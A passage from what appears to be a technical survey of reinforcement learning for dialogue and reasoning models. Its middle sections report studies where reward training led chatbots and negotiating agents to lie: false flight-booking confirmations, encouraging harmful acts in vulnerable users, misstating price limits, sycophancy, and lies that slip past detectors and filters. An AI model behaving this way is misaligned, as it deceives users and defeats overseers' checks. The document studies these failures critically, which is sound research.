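1. Reward training sets no upper limit on drift. The proof constructs a model that moves towards always writing the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the most likely correct answer. Its reward never falls below the starting value.
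2. Supervised training does set a limit. A model that gave a vanishing probability to any text in the training distribution would have an ever larger loss, and supervised training does not let the loss rise above its starting value.
3. Any limit on drift lowers the highest reward that a model can reach.

The limits in the first two theorems concern what is possible, so, as Sullivan and Koller point out, a particular supervised run may drift further than a particular reinforcement run. The theorem about reward training formalizes the fact that the reward does not depend on wording.

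They conclude from the third theorem that we may have to accept less readable reasoning in exchange for better performance. The proof does not support this, because it never uses the reasoning text. It relies only on the fact that the best possible model always gives the answer most likely to be correct, while people sometimes give other answers. The divergence becomes infinite if $\pi$ assigns zero probability to anything people might write, including their mistakes.

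We can check this by splitting the drift for one question into two parts:

$$D(P \,\|\, \pi) = D\bigl(P(z) \,\|\, \pi(z)\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\Bigl[D\bigl(P(y \mid z) \,\|\, \pi(y \mid z)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Drift can grow even when a model's reasoning stays as readable as a person's. Suppose the model's reasoning has exactly the same distribution as people's, so the first part of the drift is zero. There are two possible answers, and people choose the right one 90% of the time, whatever they wrote before it. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, its drift is 0.14. If it is wrong one time in a million, its drift is 1.06, and the drift grows without limit as its error rate approaches zero.

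Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a task most people fail, human reasoning is mostly wrong, and a model that follows wrong reasoning with right answers must have changed what the reasoning means. This reply is fair for a model that copies people's reasoning in its usual proportions. But a model could instead always write a correct and readable solution, if one exists, and its drift would also be infinite because it never writes the wrong ones. The measure therefore can't be used to tell a model that writes gibberish from one that has stopped making mistakes.

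The result also depends on the direction of the divergence. A booking model that always asks for the date has the highest possible success rate. Its divergence from the supervised model in the direction of the usual KL penalty is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$, so a limit of 0.51 does not lower the reward it can reach. In the other direction, the divergence is infinite, because the model never books at once, which the supervised model sometimes does. The theorem therefore describes a trade-off between reward and keeping some probability on worse answers, and does not show that success requires strange language.

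Legibility may still reduce performance in practice, but experiments are needed to find out. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's finding that penalizing a model for mixing languages made its reasoning easier to read but its results worse. They have not yet run their own experiments to test the third theorem.

The researchers trained three small models on school mathematics problems, with five supervised runs and five reinforcement learning runs for each. They then gave other language models the beginning of each solution, without the question, and had them predict the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the other models did this less well with the reinforced model's solutions than with the supervised model's, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was practically no difference.

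Sullivan and Koller explain this by how much each model had to learn, suggesting that drift appears when a model has to discover new behaviour. Before training, Qwen already produced a right answer to about 61% of the problems but often failed to stop after it. Llama produced a right answer to about 8% and Gemma to about 3%. Three models are too few to establish this explanation, and the supervised models learned to imitate human solutions, which probably made their reasoning easier to follow. The drift was mild. In one solution, the reinforced Llama model called the price of grooming a dog "the total cost of the dog" but still got the answer right.

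## What a narrow success measure leaves out

A dialogue model can write good English and satisfy the real person it talks to, yet still do harm that its reward does not measure. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In their test, a simulated user asks a chatbot to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The user then rates the conversation, and tends to give a low rating if the chatbot mentions the error. After training on these ratings, the chatbot told users that the booking had gone through.

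This is metric gaming, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The placeholder strings that the MultiWOZ scorer wrongly accepted were easy to spot, because anyone who read them could see the fault. A false confirmation is harder to spot, because it looks like good service until the customer gets to the airport.

### How dishonesty can grow without anyone intending it

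The argument for expecting such behaviour from reward training has four premises:

1. The reward depends on the outcome, and not on how the model brought it about.
2. The policy gradient makes any behaviour that raises the reward more likely.
3. Some behaviours that raise the reward are dishonest or harmful.
4. The supervised model already shows them often enough for training to reinforce them.

If all four are true, dishonest behaviour can become more common even though no developer asked for it, and even if the model has no intentions.

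The second premise follows from the update rule, which uses only the reward and the probabilities of the model's actions. Training makes any output that receives an above-average reward more likely, whether it is a false claim or a useful question.

When the reward depends only on the outcome, measuring the outcome more accurately prevents some errors but not all. For flights, a database check would give the false confirmation a reward of 0 because no booking exists, which is a strong reason not to rely on customers' ratings where a database is available. But the check covers only recorded facts, and the audits described earlier found forbidden actions and false statements in many conversations that had passed such a check. In a negotiation or a sales conversation, there may be no database entry that settles whether the agent behaved well.

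Rewarding only the outcome can reinforce lying when lying works, though real training runs are short and noisy and may never find the dishonest route. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) has some evidence that short training may not increase lying. The researchers tested customer-service agents on matters such as refunds and insurance claims. They first asked a neutral question to confirm that the model knew what the customer was owed. They then told the agent privately that paying out would count against it, and a judge model checked the conversation that followed for false claims. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 50 steps of GRPO, rewarding it for reaching the company's preferred outcome. The share of conversations with a lie went from 51% to 53%, with a 95% interval of −6 to +10 points for the change.

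This test is weaker than it looks because the agent itself chooses the final action, such as a card refund or store credit, so it could earn the reward by picking store credit without lying. The researchers also warn that they tried only small-scale training.

**Some effective behaviour is dishonest.** *PieArena* (2026), a comparison of negotiating agents, finds that lying more than the opponent was associated with a larger share, by 3.2 percentage points for each extra lie per message. Agents with a better reputation than their opponents took less. These are correlations, and lying does not always help. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five language models bargain over groceries before any reward training. When only one side knew both parties' price limits, a judge model rated that side as misleading, yet it got the smaller share of the gains in every case.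 But if even some lies work, training will select those. A practice negotiation also usually ends with the deal, so the reward does not account for losing a customer who never comes back.

**The supervised model already lies sometimes.** If supervised training makes dishonesty rare enough, reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. A lie that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would turn up about three times in the 33,000 practice conversations of *MUA-RL*. The rate varies widely between models. In the customer-service tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never lied under the private incentive, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in about 53% of cases, and the average over 18 models was about a quarter. The private note may inflate these figures. In the refund version, it tells the agent to avoid a cash refund "by any means available", which is close to an instruction to lie.

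### Feigned interest in worthless items

Lewis and colleagues write that their negotiating agents learned to deceive without being designed to. They found numerous cases in which an agent asked for an item that was worth nothing to it and later gave it up as a concession.

In the example dialogue, two hats are worth five points each to the agent, while four books and a ball are worth nothing to it. The agent offers the person the ball in exchange for everything else, and the person refuses. The agent then says it needs the hats and the person can have the rest, and the person accepts. The agent scores 10 points and the person scores 6.

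It is not obvious whether this is deception. The agent never says that the books are valuable to it, and opening with a demand for everything is ordinary bargaining. But the demand suggests that the books matter to the agent, and it makes the later offer look like a sacrifice. We could reasonably call this deception in a behavioural sense if it misleads people, gets the agent better deals, and became more common in training for that reason.

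There isn't enough evidence to say that reinforcement learning taught the agent to demand worthless items. Lewis and colleagues don't count these demands or compare how often supervised and reinforced agents make them. The agent in the printed dialogue also planned ahead, so planning may explain its demand as much as reinforcement learning does. A supervised model could also ask for worthless items by mistake, or because people do. Lewis and colleagues describe the people in their dataset as generally honest, but the person in this dialogue turns down the ball, saying it is worth nothing, when it is worth two points. The dataset is public, so a researcher could count demands for worthless items among people, supervised agents and reinforced agents, which would show how much of this behavior is copied.

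### Training on profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues come closer to a direct test, because they used policy-gradient training and rated honesty before and after it. In their bargaining game, the buyer has a highest price it will pay and the seller has a lowest price it will accept. Each round, both send a message and an offer, and they trade at the midpoint of their offers once the buyer's offer meets or exceeds the seller's. The reward is the share of the gap between the two limits that the trained agent wins, or 0 if there is no deal.

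They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with CISPO, a variant that caps the probability ratio instead of clipping it. GPT-5.2 rated how truthful each agent was about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for openness against its own interest. The table shows changes from the untrained model in negotiations where the trained agent knew both limits.

| Agent trained | Price, as a share of the gap | Its honesty rating |
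|---|---|---|
| buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| seller, GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| seller, CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

Both kinds of agent got better prices and lower honesty ratings. The CISPO seller pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. The seller also closed deals less often, by 28 percentage points, much like the stubborn negotiators of Lewis and colleagues.

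Lying probably increased less than the fall in honesty ratings suggests. Miceli-Barone and colleagues show two negotiations over a bag of salt, one with the original model and one with a model trained to play both sides. Both sellers open with bland remarks about a fair price. The original seller asks for $5.50, and the judge rates its honesty 2. The trained seller asks for $7.00, though it would accept $4.52, and gets a 0. The rating was supposed to cover claims about the seller's lowest price, but the trained seller's opening message makes none. The judge sees the offers and both sides' limits as well as the messages, so a greedier offer may lower the honesty rating by itself. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also say that the offers changed but the language hardly did.

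Training for profit need not have this effect if the profit depends on the customer's satisfaction. In *Conversational AI for Positive-sum Retailing under Falsehood Control*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained models to play a fruit seller and a buyer, first on human dialogues and then with REINFORCE. Only the seller knows the quality of each fruit. The seller's reward is highest when the buyer chooses the fruit with the highest total of profit and buyer satisfaction, which in 76% of the dialogues is also the best fruit for the buyer.

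A simple program counted false claims that a fruit was the best or the worst. In 423 test dialogues, it found 18 from human sellers and 32 from the supervised model. Across ten checkpoints of reinforcement learning, the count averaged 13 and ranged from 6 to 41, and only one checkpoint made more false claims than the supervised model. Part of the drop came from the seller making about half as many such claims, true or false. In the version the researchers selected, the share of deals that were best for the seller rose from 59.1% to 73.5%. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the outcome here and usually reduced a kind of dishonesty that supervised training had made worse.

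### Training on approval

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot over several rounds with KTO, a method that makes well-rated conversations more likely and badly rated ones less likely. KTO was applied to the current model's own conversations, as a policy gradient would be, so it creates the same incentive even though it is not a policy-gradient method.

Besides the false booking, the chatbot learned two other tricks in that task: acting as if it had never tried to book, and raising doubts about the trip. In a task modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted such encouragement. The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond well to it and described those users as gullible or dependent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave the others appropriate advice.

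The researchers chose the simulated users' tastes, which assumes the third premise instead of testing it. The results are better evidence for the second and fourth premises. The starting model had already had safety training and behaved well almost all the time, yet the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. So a model that behaves well in ordinary tests can still produce enough bad replies for training to reinforce them.

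Real users' ratings can cause a milder form of the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them regardless of the facts. The company later explained that several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

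### Winning an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, 20 simulated readers voted, and the model trained on the winner. This method, called rejection fine-tuning, closely resembles REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for the winner, 0 for the loser and no baseline. A second method also trained the model to predict the readers' comments.

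The abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation in social media posts, alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. The absolute rates for the second version of the training are less alarming.

| Share of messages with | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
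| populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, and rejection fine-tuning alone moved all ten in the same directions. El and Zou also used a second simulated audience, described by age, income and education instead of by biography. With that audience, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose again on average, but campaign disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

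People also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The increase in false claims cannot explain this preference. Misrepresentation rose by 0.32 percentage points, or about three of the 1,024 pitches tested, and even if each of those had turned a certain loss into a certain win, the preference rate would have risen by only 0.3 points. The pitches therefore improved mostly for other reasons, while becoming slightly less honest. The "bargain" in the paper's title fits this result poorly, because training could apparently have produced nearly all of the gain without the added false claims.

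### When more training makes the model worse

Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the measured score keeps rising while the intended quality falls. It is easy to miss because it can follow a period in which both improve.

Suppose a booking has failed and the model has three possible replies. A vague reply gets a good rating from 30% of customers, and 30% can travel. An honest explanation with an alternative flight gets 70% on both counts. A false claim of success gets 90% good ratings, and nobody can travel. The supervised model gives these replies probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. We can calculate the effect of stronger optimisation with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

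| $\beta$ | Vague reply | Honest explanation | False claim | Good ratings | Customers who can travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervised model | 60% | 39% | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 78% | 5% | 65% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 82% | 16% | 72% | 58% |
| 0.05 | under 1% | 42% | 58% | 82% | 29% |
| 0.02 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% | 90% | under 1% |

At first, honest explanations and false claims both replace vague replies. Honest explanations are far more common to begin with, so customers benefit. Once the vague replies are gone, the only way to raise the ratings is to replace honest explanations with false claims. A developer who chose the model with the best ratings would then choose the worst one in the table. Williams and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint with the highest reward because they expected a developer to choose that one.

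### Adding rewards and penalties

The obvious repair is to reward honesty as well as success. Suppose the program subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a detector finds a false statement. If lying raises the chance of success by $\Delta$ and the detector catches a fraction $d$ of lies, the penalty makes lying unprofitable only if

$$\lambda d > \Delta.$$

If a lie adds 0.3 to the chance of success and the detector catches it 40% of the time, the penalty $\lambda$ must be above 0.75 for the lie to lower the expected reward. But the detection rate $d$ varies between lies. A penalty that stops the average lie can still let a subtler one raise the expected reward, and training will then reinforce the subtler lie.

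Liao and colleagues subtracted 2 from the fruit seller's reward if it made a false claim about the best or worst fruit. The number of false claims fell to 0 or 1 at every checkpoint, but the true claims disappeared too, and at some checkpoints the seller no longer used the words "the best" at all. We should expect this if the seller is bad at distinguishing true claims from false ones, because learning to make no claims is easier than learning to make only true ones. About 39% of the supervised model's claims were false, so each claim would lower the reward by an average of 0.78, while a successful sale adds only 1. The researchers then tried a smaller penalty and, separately, a bonus for making such claims. Both changes brought back some true claims, but also some false ones.

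A penalty on false statements also misses true statements that mislead. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measure the listener's beliefs instead. In a house sale, for example, a language model estimates after each reply what the buyer believes about five features of the house, and a program compares the estimate with the truth. If the house has no garage and the buyer's belief in one rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the error on that feature rises by 0.4, regardless of the seller's wording. This measure agreed with human judgements of deception better than the existing measures they tested. Abdulhai and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with a reward against deception reduced deception by 77.6%, but they compared against other instruction-tuned models, so the figure does not isolate the effect of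 the added reward. The method also needs a known truth for every feature, and it would not detect a chatbot that encourages a user to do something harmful without misinforming them.

Changing which outcome earns the reward may work better. In the customer-service tests, the researchers also trained the Llama model to imitate its own conversations that had ended with the customer getting what they were owed. The share of conversations containing a lie fell from 51% to 40%, the only clear change in lie frequency from any of their training.

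### Limits and filters

A hard constraint blocks an action however much reward it would bring, whereas a penalty can be outweighed by a higher chance of success. For example, a reservation system can block a flight change until the customer has seen the fee and confirmed, which would have prevented the unwanted Saturday booking described earlier. But a constraint applies only to what passes through the software, so this one would not have stopped the chatbot that gave false information about a booking. For that case, a designer could have the booking system send the confirmation itself and tell customers to trust nothing else.

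Williams and colleagues instead tried filtering the training data, using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk people out of the booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This earned better ratings than admitting failure, and the filter often missed it. The researchers also mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, which barely reduced harmful replies in the therapy task but improved the model's scores on public safety benchmarks. That is arguably worse than no effect, because the better scores would falsely reassure a developer.

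### Stopping early and asking people

Stopping early can help if the developer can tell when to stop, but even perfect timing does not avoid the harm. In the table above, the share of customers who can travel peaks at about 61%, near $\beta = 0.14$, where the false claim is already about nine times as common as in the supervised model. Finding the peak requires measuring how many customers can actually travel, and a developer who had that measure could have used it as the reward. Curves from real runs are also less smooth. The fruit seller's false claims went from 7 to 41 to 9 at three successive checkpoints.

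People who read conversations can notice things that no formula covers, but they need the right information. A reviewer with the tool's log can see that a booking failed, but the customer has no log. Customers who trust the assistant also miss more lies. In the customer-service tests, simulated customers who started out suspicious caught about 72% of lies, and trusting ones caught 32%, averaged over the 11 models that lied most.

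Reviewers can also miss rare failures if they sample conversations at random. If a model misbehaves with only 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations will include two with those users on average, and has a 13% chance of including none. Reviewers would do better to look first at conversations with users who seem vulnerable, and to compare how the model answers the same request from different people.

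Somebody also has to act on what the reviewers find. Before the GPT-4o update came out, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its automatic tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well.

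## New skill or better selection among old ones

Reward training can strengthen only what a model already tries, such as a false flight confirmation or a useful question about the date. This raises the question of whether this second stage teaches a dialogue model new skills or mostly helps it choose better among things it could already say.

### Sharpening and discovery

Sharpening means raising the probability of conversations that the supervised model could already produce. Discovery means reaching successful conversations that it practically never produced.

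"Practically never" depends on how many attempts we allow. If a model completes a task with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, known as pass@k, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 5% success rate has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. With a success rate of one in a million, that chance is 0.006%. A network gives almost any sequence of words a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts almost nothing would count as a discovery. The same improvement can therefore count as discovery if the model before fine-tuning is allowed 16 attempts, and as sharpening if it is allowed 1,000.

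The update rule favours sharpening, because it strengthens common actions faster than rare ones, as the booking example showed. For a single decision, let $z_a$ be the logit of action $a$, $r(a)$ its expected reward and $J$ the average reward. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a) - J\bigr).$$

The factor $\pi(a)$ makes the gradient tiny for a rare action, and a real run may never sample such an action. If the supervised model gives the action a probability of 0.00001 and the decision comes up once per conversation, 33,000 practice conversations have a 28% chance of including it.

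Machine translation researchers noticed this before current language models existed. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out that a pretrained translation model puts most of its probability on a few words. REINFORCE therefore mostly samples those words, and training tends to make them even more probable. A reply, *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), found that policy gradients could still help a model adapt to a new kind of text. BLEU rose from 20.35 to 22.62, or to 24.53 with an average-reward baseline. A constant reward brought no improvement, so the gain depended on what the reward measured.

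Better selection at each step can nevertheless add up to a new skill. Suppose a difficult booking needs ten good decisions, and the supervised model makes each with probability 0.3, so it completes the booking about six times in a million. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the success rate becomes 35%, even though the supervised model already made each good decision fairly often.

The model would probably learn nothing from training on that booking alone, because every attempt would fail. But easier bookings that need only two of the decisions succeed 9% of the time, and practice on them can improve the decisions two at a time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training builds new chains of reasoning in this way, from sub-tasks the model can already solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly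 argues that a curriculum, which introduces tasks in a planned order, can take a model beyond its starting abilities.

### Choosing the best of several replies

If the supervised model sometimes produces good replies, a developer can look for them without further training. Best-of-$N$ selection draws $N$ replies, scores each one and sends the highest-scoring one. When 30% of replies are good, at least one in a set of eight is good 94% of the time.

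Choosing the best of several answers is simple for a mathematics problem or a program, because software can check each finished answer. In conversation, the database check comes only at the end, and no user will hold eight conversations with the same system so that it can keep the best one. The system must therefore score each possible reply by predicting how the conversation will turn out after it. It can do this by simulating the rest of the conversation or by learning from recorded conversations what tends to follow.

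### Planning by simulated continuations

Lewis and colleagues used simulation for their negotiator. Their supervised model predicts both players' words, so it can write the rest of a game by itself. Before each message, the planning algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample 10 candidate messages from the model.
2. After each candidate, sample 5 continuations to the end of the negotiation, with the model writing both sides.
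3. For each continuation, predict the final division and multiply the agent's points by the model's probability for that division. An uncertain division therefore counts for less.
4. Send the candidate with the highest average.

The table shows results against the frozen supervised model. A deal is efficient if neither player could have done better without the other doing worse.

| Agent | Its score | Opponent's score | Efficient deals |
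|---|---|---|---|
| supervised | 5.4 | 5.5 | 49.6% |
| reinforced | 7.1 | 4.2 | 58.6% |
| supervised, with planning | 7.3 | 5.1 | 63.7% |
| reinforced, with planning | 8.3 | 4.2 | 74.8% |

Planning without reinforcement gained 1.9 points, slightly more than the 1.7 from reinforcement alone. Every message sent this way was one that the supervised model had generated within ten tries. In self-play, 76% of the supervised model's messages were copies of sentences in the training data. Selecting among old replies was therefore enough to match reinforcement's score, and it lowered the opponent's score much less.

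Planning changed the choice of message far more than reinforcement did, although the two methods scored equally. Lewis and colleagues had each agent rank 2,083 human messages at points in recorded games. On average, the supervised model ranked the message the person had actually sent 522nd, the reinforced model 518th and the planning agent 844th. Combining the methods produced higher scores than either did alone. Perhaps reinforcement supplied better candidates and planning chose among them, but the experiment doesn't test this.

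Selection can also lead the agent into conversations that the supervised model rarely has. If the model would choose each selected message one time in ten, it would produce four such messages in a row about once in 10,000 games. Planning can therefore discover rare conversations through more selective choices at each step, much as training can.

The test was also unusually favorable to planning, because the model simulating the opponent had the same parameters as the real opponent, though it had no access to the opponent's values. Against people, planning alone still outperformed the supervised agent, but reinforcement learning alone did not.

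Planning takes more computation than reinforcement when the system is in use. With 50 continuations per message and about three messages per game, the agent simulates about 4,200 continuations in 28 games, which is more than the 4,086 conversations in its whole reinforcement stage. Reinforcement makes most sense when a system will hold many conversations and has to reply quickly.

### Learning from recordings alone

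An offline method learns from recorded conversations and their outcomes without holding any new ones. Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *CHAI*, built one for a seller of second-hand goods. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on human bargaining dialogues, then trained a second network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the reward still to come after reply $a$ in situation $s$. The seller's reward was ten times the ratio of the sale price to the asking price, or −20 if the negotiation ended in a rejection.

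The estimate learns towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_i Q(s', a_i),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are replies that the language model proposes there. Without this restriction to proposed replies, the maximum would tend to pick some strange string whose value the network had badly overestimated. The flight-booking policy that followed estimated rewards alone had failed for this reason.

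In use, the language model proposes five sentences, the program adds five possible prices, and the second network scores all 25 combinations. The seller usually sends one of the best, with some randomness for variety. Verma and colleagues report better prices and more deals than earlier reinforcement learning methods achieved.

This is selection again, since the seller can send only what the language model proposes. Training without a simulated partner has the advantage that the seller can't learn to exploit one, but it also gives the seller no practice in the situations that its own choices create. A reward based on price also does not penalize made-up claims. In one printed conversation with a person, the seller says that a phone comes with a charger and is only a month old, neither of which is in the advertisement.

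### Imitating only the successes

A developer can also let the model converse, keep the successful conversations and train on them with the supervised loss. This is REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, as long as the developer collects new conversations from the model after each update.

In the booking example, the model asks for the date 60% of the time, and 60% of all its conversations succeed. It asked for the date in 80% of the successful conversations (0.48 of 0.60), so a model that copies them exactly will ask 80% of the time. A second round of copying raises this to 91% and a third to 97%. Over the three rounds, the success rate rises from 60% to 70%, 76% and 78%, approaching the 80% it would reach if the model always asked. A single round keeps too many lucky guesses, because conversations in which the model books the right day without asking also count as successes.

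*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared repeated imitation of successes with GRPO, which also learns from failures. The two methods gave similar results on science questions, both in what the model learned and in how far it moved from the original. Training on the model's own answers mattered more than giving negative weights to the wrong ones. The experiment had no conversation partner, and imitating successes may be less efficient in dialogue, where luck affects the outcome more.

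### Many attempts at a mathematics problem

The modern dispute began with work on single answers rather than dialogues. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. They sampled many answers to each problem and counted it as solved if any answer was right.

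The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of problems solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

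Training can raise a model's average accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose the original model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, so it will almost certainly solve all ten if given 128 attempts at each. If training raises the success rate to 90% on six of the problems and reduces it to zero on the other four, the single-attempt average rises from 5% to 54%, but the model can't solve more than six problems however many attempts it gets.

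Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had answered correctly and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. They also found that the original model assigned fairly high probability to the reinforced model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Adding a KL penalty left success on one attempt about the same but greatly reduced success within 128 attempts. Training on a stronger model's solutions raised the success rate at every number of attempts. If dialogue works the same way, new behaviour is more likely to come from a stronger model's examples than from reward.

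Studies of the models' predictions and internal workings mostly suggest that reinforcement learning improves selection among old skills. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that even where the original and reinforced models' predictions differ most, the reinforced model's preferred token was usually already among the original's top candidates. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that training mainly amplifies reasoning patterns that dominate from its earliest stages. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the output probabilities without reshaping how the network represents arithmetic errors. In contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features that appeared only after training. But several respond to stock phrases such as "we can write",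 which the original model could surely have produced, so they are weak evidence of a new ability.

Sullivan and Koller's results on three small models suggest that reinforcement works better than supervised training on human solutions when a model already has the skill, but worse when it mostly lacks it. Qwen, which already solved most of the school problems, reached 79% with reinforcement and 63% with supervised training. Llama reached 23% with reinforcement and 32% with supervised training, and Gemma reached 12% and 24%. Sullivan and Koller regard the gains of Llama and Gemma under reinforcement as discovery. But accuracy on one attempt can't establish that, since a model that solves a problem 8% of the time is almost certain to solve it within 64 attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, holds that reward sharpens what a model can already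 do and may also unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

If a fine-tuned dialogue model solves fewer tasks than the original model when both get 128 attempts per task, the difference may not matter much in use, because a customer has only one conversation. It matters more to a developer who hopes that further training will eventually enable the model to solve tasks it always fails.

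### Agents that act over several turns

Yue and colleagues left open whether training over several turns would give a different result. Three studies from 2026 suggest that it can, although none involves customers.

*KARL* (2026) trained an agent that searches for information. After training, its best score in two attempts exceeded the original model's best in sixteen, and it solved some questions the original had not. But sixteen attempts are too few to rule out sharpening, since in many of the mathematics comparisons the original models overtook the trained ones only after more attempts than that.

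In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions, either by imitation of example searches or with GRPO. For each version, the table gives the number of test questions, out of 100 of each kind, that it solved at least once in 64 attempts. Each attempt allowed up to five rounds of search.

| Test questions | Original | Supervised | Reinforced |
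|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the original and reinforced models performed about equally with one attempt, and the gap widened with more attempts, the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement expands what an agent can do. But the numbers are small. The reinforced model solved five questions that the original didn't and missed one that the original solved. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time. On the mathematics questions, which weren't used in training, each model solved three that the other missed.

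The comparison with supervised training is firmer. The reinforced model solved nine of the dependent questions that the supervised model missed, and missed only one that the supervised model solved. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. But the supervised model learned from example searches that a program had built from annotations, and these may not have been good ones to copy. Zhai and colleagues' explanation is close to sharpening. They say the agent shifts towards strategies it already had and mainly gets better at using what it finds.

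Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that agents trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the original models as the number of attempts grew, on tests that included programming, tool use and database queries. But when they compared individual steps, giving both versions of a 4-billion-parameter model the same situation, the version trained with reinforcement learning chose the better action in only 46.8% of programming cases and 42.8% of cases in a grid game.

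The reinforced model was better at recovering from mistakes. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, it chose the better next step about two thirds of the time. It then completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the original model, and 51.3% of the games, against 38.6%. Practice could plausibly help a dialogue model in the same way, because recordings of good clerks contain few examples of recovery. But recovery takes extra turns, and when Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few, the advantage shrank and on some tests reversed. A strict limit on conversation length could therefore remove much of the gain.

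On command-line tasks, the reinforced model's individual actions were still fairly likely under the original model, on average about a seventh as probable as the original's own actions. Over whole successful attempts, though, the reinforced model gave its own text about $e^{228}$, or $10^{99}$, times the probability that the original did. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that training combines plausible steps into sequences that the original would hardly ever produce. The size of the ratio is weak evidence of new skill, because it also depends on the wording of the agent's reasoning. Making each token just 5% more probable would produce a ratio this large over 4,700 tokens, even if the model had only learned to phrase the same plan differently.

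### Why reward can beat likelihood

Even if reinforcement learning only selects among skills a model already has, one might expect supervised training on the same data to do as well. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines this puzzle for models that summarise text, using human comparisons of pairs of summaries. A developer can train the summarising model directly on these comparisons, or first train a reward model on them and then use its scores to train the summarising model by reinforcement learning. The second route adds no human judgements, and Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions both routes lead to the same model.

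In their experiments, the model trained on its own summaries still did better than the one trained directly. It wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and it then trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred its summaries to the directly trained model's by 10 to 12 points across different amounts of data. Both models were trained with the same optimiser, which learns from preferred and rejected pairs and is not a policy-gradient method.

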